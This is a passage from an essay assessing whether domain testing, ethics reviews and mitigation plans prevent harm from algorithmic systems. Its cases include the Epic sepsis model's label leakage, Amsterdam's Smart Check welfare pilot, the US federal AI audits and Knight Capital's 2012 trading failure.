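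The claim can be tested only if "correctness" means something narrower, such as outputs being right by the field's own standard. By that definition, mathematics is a small counterexample. If Lean had verified all 1,665 papers, reviewers would have saved a lot of time, but they would still have had to decide which results mattered, and some authors might have been unable to explain their own proofs.

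Defenders can still recommend broader reviews, including ethics reviews. But they would need to specify the questions before deployment, and accept that a serious harm that a completed review misses is evidence that checking was not enough. Harms that build up across many institutions are the hardest for them to account for, because every institution could complete its own review honestly and find nothing wrong.

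## Does testing in the domain catch the errors that matter?

Medicine is a good field for examining the claim that testing prevents harm. Doctors are used to demanding evidence before they adopt a treatment, and researchers have spent years studying the Epic sepsis model, a widely used hospital program. Its history shows which errors tests can find and how late they can find them.

### Six steps of domain validation

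A hospital might consider using software that reads patients' records and warns staff when somebody may be developing sepsis. Fully validating the software in its domain would take six steps, each of which can reveal errors that the earlier ones miss.

1. The hospital defines the use and the right answer. It decides who will receive the warnings, how early a warning must arrive to be useful, and which patients count as having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in anywhere from 1.2% to 2.9% of them. This step can reveal that a system predicts the wrong thing, or predicts it too late.
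2. The developer tests the model on records that it kept out of the training data. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases. Results for separate groups of patients can expose more, since, as Gitau warns, a good average may hide failure on the cell types most common in aggressive myeloma. But held-out records usually come from the same hospitals as the training data and share their peculiarities.
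3. Researchers test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.
4. The hospital runs the software silently on current patients, without showing staff the scores. This can reveal that a blood result which looks available at noon in old records actually reaches the software at one o'clock. It also stops the warnings from influencing the evidence. Some definitions of sepsis depend on whether staff ordered antibiotics and cultures, so a warning that prompts those orders can make itself look correct.
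5. The hospital runs a controlled trial, in which chance decides which patients or staff get the warnings. This can find software that is accurate but helps nobody, or that leads to needless treatment. In a trial of a sepsis alert with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues found that the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it.
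6. The hospital keeps measuring accuracy after launch, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by the news site STAT which found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time.

"Validated" therefore means little unless the seller says which steps the system has passed. Many hospitals don't reach the third step. In a national survey published in 2025, Nong and colleagues found that only 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data.

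### How the Epic sepsis model failed

More than half of American hospitals use electronic records software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict sepsis. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a regression that used fixed weights to combine facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100.

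Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, using the scores that the model had calculated every 15 minutes. The AUC was only 0.63. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, which gives the following results:

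| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that it flagged, was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Its specificity, the share of other stays that it correctly left alone, was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The prevalence of sepsis was 6.6%. The share of flagged stays that really involved sepsis follows from these three numbers:

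share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%

There were about seven false alarms for every correct one, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. In a hospital where only 2% of stays involved sepsis, about 4% of the alarms from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

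Even a correct alert is useful only if staff haven't already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. With so few useful alerts, doctors might stop paying attention. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors tuned the alerts out or hospitals turned them off.

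Epic and its critics were partly measuring different things. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic objected in a statement to MedCity News (2021) that the study ignored the analysis and "fine tuning" that hospitals need to do before deployment. But Michigan's alert threshold was within the range that Epic recommended, and a different threshold could not have raised the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Hospitals also could not adjust the model's weights.

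### Predicting what doctors already suspected

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders antibiotics before the patient meets the formal definition. The order raises the model's score, and when the patient later meets the definition, the score counts as a correct prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

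*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing mattered. It calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
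| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the scores that could have told doctors something new, the model did no better than guessing.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because earlier scores are also based on less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as an input is a likely reason for the poor performance, but they did not retrain Epic's model without that input to test this.

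An ordinary test on held-out records would have missed the leak, because those records contain the same antibiotic orders. Testing at a new hospital showed that something was wrong, but finding the cause required checking whether the warning came before the doctor's own suspicion. That check belongs in the first step of validation, before anyone calculates an AUC.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the faults that researchers had found.

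The new version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its flags were correct, roughly double the old version's share.

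Wong, Currey and colleagues also found good reasons to keep testing locally. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study left out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, so the threshold caught only about 42% of all the cases there.

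The four health systems were already using the new version's alerts during the study, so the alerts may have influenced which patients met the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running a locally trained copy for almost six months without showing its alerts to clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used in training. It did not fall when they discarded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, which suggests that Epic had fixed much of the leak. But it fell to 0.75 when they discarded scores recorded after the first order for lactate, another test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Between 6% and 11% of flagged visits involved sepsis, depending on the definition.

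Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. But Dutta and colleagues point out that hospitals may have recorded more mild cases once staff were looking for sepsis. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. Recording another 50 patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive, lowers the rate to 13% without saving anyone.

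Testing therefore found the errors that mattered, and the developer corrected many of them. But the outside test came three years after release, when hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model, and not all of them stopped using it afterwards. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

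How much the old model harmed patients is less clear, because none of these studies counted injuries it caused. A doctor who ignores a useless alert may treat the patient just as well as before.

### Do better models still need testing?

The original Epic model was simple, so we cannot infer much about today's AI from its failure. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is far more capable. It coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, as a panel of doctors would. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that, in a study published in *Science* on 22 October, MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

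The cases were 304 of the hardest from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for those who could not. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These differences are large enough that hospitals should take them seriously.

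They still leave several of the six steps undone. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, while the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

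Journal cases are also unusual because they almost always end in a diagnosis worth publishing. Suppose 10,000 people visit a clinic with headaches, and ten of them have a rare disease. A system that recognised the disease 83% of the time but wrongly suspected it in 2% of the other patients would correctly flag about eight people and wrongly flag about 200. Difficult journal cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would make this mistake with ordinary patients.

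A system may also do worse when people describe their own symptoms. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation and decided what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

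The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the correct suggestion from those the chatbot offered. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

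The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and its participants were acting out a situation rather than worrying about their own health. A newer model might ask better questions and explain itself more clearly. But testing the model alone would have missed the problem in this study, so a higher score on such a test is poor evidence that a developer has solved it.

Results can be better when professionals use the system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problem it found. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had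 the tool.

Penda had to train and encourage its staff to act on the warnings, so another clinic might not get the same benefit just by installing the software. The reviewers worked from written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were recovering. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the research.

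MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening, provides stronger evidence. It assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not establish whether fewer women died, and its results may not apply to countries with less experienced radiologists.

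MASAI shows that testing can help deployment as well as hinder it. The trial gave hospitals a good reason to use AI in screening, which scores on old scans alone would not have done. Better models could make a good trial result more likely, but they would still need to be tested in a trial.

General-purpose systems also have many more uses to test. Burden points out that the number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If patients differ in 20 yes-or-no ways that affect the right answer, there are more than a million combinations. A hospital can limit the problem by approving a system for one use at a time, but staff may then use it for something else.

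### Letting AI do the checking

AI can also make some checks much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first fixed bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

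A proof can rule out rare errors that tests would probably miss. If a program handles 300 randomly chosen inputs correctly, an engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1% of inputs. A proof can cover every input, within stated limits. For example, Claude proved that certain test programs for a RISC-V software library could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error.

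Somebody also has to choose the right property to prove, as with mathematical proofs in Lean. Engineers could have proved that Robodebt's software always divided annual income by 26 correctly, and the debts would still have been false. Comparing the results with people's payslips would have shown the error.

AI could make that kind of check cheaper too. An agency might have a second system read every file and look for mistakes, where a human auditor could read only a few dozen. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first gets 2% of cases wrong. If the checker misses one in ten of those errors, 0.2% of cases remain wrong. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first system and misses half of the errors, 1% remain wrong, and the agency may be more confident than it should be. To find out which is true, the agency would need people to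 check a random sample of cases independently.

### Fields without an agreed right answer

Experts define sepsis in several ways, but doctors agree that the aim is to keep the patient alive. In child welfare and sentencing, people may disagree about the aim.

A screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A high score counts as correct if they remove a child who was safe, and a low score may count as correct if they leave a child in danger. The model can therefore do well in testing by reproducing the authorities' mistakes.

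This resembles the leak in Epic's model, because the measured outcome depends on what staff did. Kamran and colleagues could reduce the problem by discarding the later scores. A child welfare agency cannot do the same, because it has no complete record of which children were in danger. Researchers can compare the scores with other evidence, such as hospital treatment for injuries, but much neglect causes no injury that a hospital would record.

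Gitau suggests keeping experts' disagreement in the data rather than replacing it with the majority's answer. If six of ten experienced caseworkers would investigate a report, the agency would record 60% rather than "investigate". Gitau also recommends that a system pass ambiguous cases to a person. Both precautions are sensible and could stop an agency from presenting a close judgment as a fact, but neither would show whether the six caseworkers were right.

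In these fields, testing can still find many faults. An agency can check whether its software uses the correct records, gives similar families similar scores, and predicts what it is supposed to predict. A tool that failed these tests would be unfit for use, whatever one's views on child welfare.

Judges can also accept the same prediction and disagree about the sentence. Suppose an accurate model gives a 19-year-old burglar a 60% chance of being arrested again. One judge might impose a longer sentence to protect the public, while another might impose a shorter one because the burglar is young and less to blame. A test can show whether the 60% figure is accurate, but lawmakers and courts have to decide whether anyone should spend longer in prison because of it.

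## Do ethics reviews and impact assessments change what is deployed?

Testing can show whether a prediction is accurate, but people still have to decide whether an institution should make it at all and consider whom it might hurt. Ethics reviews and impact assessments are meant to get people to do this before a system goes into use. An impact assessment is a structured document that states whom a system may affect, how, and what the institution will do about it. The main kinds of review differ in who conducts them and what the reviewer can stop.

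| Review | Who carries it out | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| US research ethics boards | A committee at the university or hospital | Research on people |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | A panel of academics from several fields | Grant money |
| Impact statements at NeurIPS, an AI conference | The paper's own authors, with ethics reviewers for worrying cases | Publication at the conference |
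| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department that will use the system | Little by itself, but the score determines which safeguards apply |
| New York City's audit law for hiring tools | An independent auditor, whom the employer or seller pays | Use of a tool that nobody has audited |
| US rules for high-impact federal AI | The agency that uses the system | Use without the required safeguards, unless the agency grants a waiver |
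| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Mostly the developer, and also public bodies that use the system | Sale or use of a system that breaks the rules |

### Reviews of research

American universities and hospitals need approval from an institutional review board for most federally funded research on people. The board includes at least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution. It weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and can demand changes or refuse approval. The institution's leaders cannot overrule a refusal.

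However, under the federal rules, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. If researchers want to train a program to recognise faces, the board can ask whether the people in the photographs consented and whether the files are secure, but it should not ask what the police might do with the program. This limit is there for a good reason, because a committee that could veto research for its political consequences might block a study whose likely answer it disliked. But the limit also excludes from review most of the harms that worry people about AI.

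The boards also rarely review deployments. A hospital that assigns patients at random to test a sepsis alert is doing research and needs approval, but switching on the alert for everyone usually counts as ordinary business and needs none. Hospitals therefore face more review when they gather evidence about the alert.

It is unclear how well ethics review boards protect even research participants. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that federal health officials work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

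Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the risks to society that the federal rules exclude. Researchers applying for certain AI grants describe their project's main risks to society, the principles they would use to reduce them, and how the project's design applies those principles. The funder first chooses proposals on their merits. A review panel then reads their statements and may ask for changes, and the funder releases the money only after the panel has finished.

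Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who designed the scheme, reported on its first 41 proposals. The panel asked ten of the 35 smaller projects to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging for such an inexpensive procedure. But the researchers were assessing a process that controlled their funding, and changing a project's design may not reduce harm. The panel also doesn't review AI that companies build with their own money.

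NeurIPS tried something similar at the publication stage in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors had already finished the research by then, so the statement could change how they presented a method but was unlikely to change whether they built it. They also had little reason to describe a serious danger to the people deciding whether to accept their paper. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all the 2020 statements, concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

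### Scores and audits

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support many administrative decisions. The topics of its roughly 100 questions include the people affected, the data and whether officials can reverse a mistake. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the upper two, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the result of the assessment.

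The department also gets points for the safeguards it describes. If it earns at least 80% of the available points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would be at the third level, which starts just above 50%, but the reduction would move it to the second, where the department could let the software decide without a person. This rewards departments for planning safeguards, but it also lets them trade human decision-making for other safeguards through a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

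Since July 2023, employers in New York City have been allowed to use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote only if an outside auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a longstanding American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

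Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers an employer only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because rejected candidates seldom know what software screened them.

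The EU's AI Act has broader requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design systems that people can oversee. In most cases they will certify their own compliance. Public bodies will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system, and national authorities will be able to take unlawful systems off the market. There is no evidence yet of these duties' effect, because the EU has postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

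### High-impact uses in the US government

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set similar rules for federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rules require minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and staff training. An agency can waive a requirement, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

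Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The news site FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. Some had reclassified uses so that the rules no longer applied. That may be legitimate, because a cautious agency could have initially listed a harmless system. But agencies decide for themselves whether they have to do the extra work.

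The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that officials had missed the deadline because they put adopting AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance, MeriTalk reports. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a process to ensure that the risks of any AI technology are assessed before it is allowed onto the department's network.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in September 2026. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses for AI. Only one of the five cases the auditors looked at had documents describing how staff had tested it, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

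IRS managers and data scientists said that they had checked the data for the four systems, and the auditors accepted that such checks were taking place. But without a record of the checks, nobody else can repeat them, notice if they left out a group of taxpayers, or find out later what the agency knew. The IRS agreed that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, it would complete impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use. These assessments could lead the agency to change or withdraw a system, but they come too late to influence the decision to deploy it.

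GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the Department of Defense's Responsible AI programme, which started with ethical principles in 2020 and grew to 64 planned pieces of work. A central office provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still unfinished. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

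The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap and thought collaboration would have helped. The council still has no charter saying how often it must meet.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in four cases, officials said none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force said it could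 not see enough of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Ten systems are too few to represent the department's 378 or more uses of AI.

The two audits show that a government can adopt demanding rules and then not hire enough people to apply them. They also show that outside auditors can get results, since both agencies accepted the recommendations and the IRS said it had already standardised its data checks. Neither audit measured harm to anyone.

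### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

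Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigative report by three news organisations, describes the project. The city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out nationality, gender and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score.

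The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register also lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, disagreed. Its comments led the city to use fewer facts and to exclude age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would score 1,000 people to find about 30. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the experiment.

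Officials had decided that a fair model would spread wrongful investigations equally across groups. If it flagged 10% of honest Dutch applicants, for example, it should flag about 10% of honest foreign applicants. The first version failed this test in May 2022. Applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities, and men were 14% more likely than women.

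The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The team then gave less weight in training to past cases in which investigators had found significant errors by people with non-Western nationalities, and more weight to such cases among people with Western nationalities. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and traits that distinguished the two groups. In the next tests, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate.

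From April to July 2023, Smart Check processed real applications. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. The city then abandoned the model, which, according to the Pulitzer Center, was still neither fair nor effective enough and had biases, including one against women.

One possible reason is that the model was trained only on people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, but in the pilot it was used to assess everyone who applied. A correction that balances errors among people chosen for investigation may not balance them among all applicants. Correcting for nationality could also shift errors onto other groups, including women.

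### Did the review fail?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought Smart Check had problems nobody could fix. In his view, the review failed because the city spent years on a bad idea and then tried it on people who needed money to live on. The formal assessments look weak, since none of them stopped the project and the experts who approved it did not foresee the result.

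But the review as a whole also included the bias tests and the pilot, and those worked. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to find out whether the model worked, rather than continue regardless of the result. New York's transit authority, by contrast, ignored the result of its facial recognition pilot. Many institutions never check their models for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

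The case therefore supports review that includes evidence from real use and a willingness to stop the project, but gives much less support to approval based on documents. It also doesn't show that applicants are better off without Smart Check, because their applications went back to caseworkers, who have biases of their own.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare applicants, objected that scoring everybody to catch a few was disproportionate. A successful pilot would not have answered that objection, because a fairer model would still have scored everybody. Only people with the authority to decide how the city treats applicants could settle the matter, and the council had no veto.

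### Paperwork and delay

Critics complain that review turns into paperwork, and the evidence from New York and Washington gives them good reason. According to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department relied on staff to report their own uses of AI once a year, and warned that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security". Even a careful document can go out of date. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at assessing applications and treating groups equally.

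Paperwork has some value if outsiders can read it. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot, so they could confirm the bias themselves. Wright and colleagues could count the missing audits in New York only because the law required employers to post their audits.

Other critics worry that review keeps useful systems from people who need them. When OMB issued its 2025 rules, a White House fact sheet said that agencies' chief AI officers should be advocates of AI "rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", according to MeriTalk. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that complying with federal policy was one of its challenges in using AI. But FedScoop reports that the department's inspector general found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced oversight of the AI chat tools its staff use, and that the department did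 too little to manage the risks.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often the review catches a bad system. Suppose a government plans ten systems. Nine would each bring £1 million of benefits a year, and the tenth would do £30 million of damage before anybody stopped it. Holding all ten back for a six-month review costs £4.5 million in lost benefits. If the review has a 50% chance of catching the bad system, it prevents an expected £15 million of damage. If the chance is only 10%, the expected saving falls to £3 million, and the government would do better without the review.

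Both complaints can therefore be true of the same review, because one that is mostly paperwork still causes delay but catches very little. Almost no institution measures what share of problems its reviews catch. Amsterdam might have learned sooner that Smart Check didn't work if it had run the model alongside its caseworkers without showing them the results, and had investigators examine a random sample of all applications, including those that nobody had flagged. Some honest applicants would have been investigated unnecessarily, but the city would have had evidence about the full range of applicants before relying on the model to choose whom to investigate.

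## Do mitigation plans limit the damage when a system fails?

Tests and reviews miss some faults, so an institution also has to decide in advance what it will do when a system goes wrong. A promise to monitor the software and respond appropriately commits nobody to anything. A benefits agency that uses software to stop payments could turn the promise into a plan by settling six things:

1. Which failures it expects. For example, the software may stop payments to people who had a good reason for missing a deadline.
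2. How it will notice each one. Every week, staff could phone 50 people chosen at random from those whose payments had stopped. Complaints alone would miss the people who give up.
3. When it will stop. The agency might switch the software off if more than two of the 50 had a good reason.
4. Who can switch it off. This person should not need permission from the manager whose budget depends on the savings.
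5. What will replace it. The agency needs enough trained caseworkers to handle claims by hand.
6. What it owes the people it has harmed. It should tell them what happened, let them appeal and repay their losses.

The agency can calculate how often its threshold would trigger a halt. A week's calls would trigger one 89% of the time if 10% of the stopped payments were wrong, and 8% of the time if 2% were wrong. Officials who choose a threshold after seeing the results can always decide that the results aren't bad enough to justify a halt. Horizon and Robodebt showed that individual appeals may not stop a faulty system, so the plan can't use the sixth item in place of the second and third.

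### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software nearly destroyed Knight Capital, which then handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power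 Peg started up and, because the counter had been moved, kept sending orders.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, above the widely quoted early estimate of $440 million.

Knight had several chances to limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but reaching the limit did not stop any orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second.

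Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. They had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well, so Knight's fallback made the problem worse.

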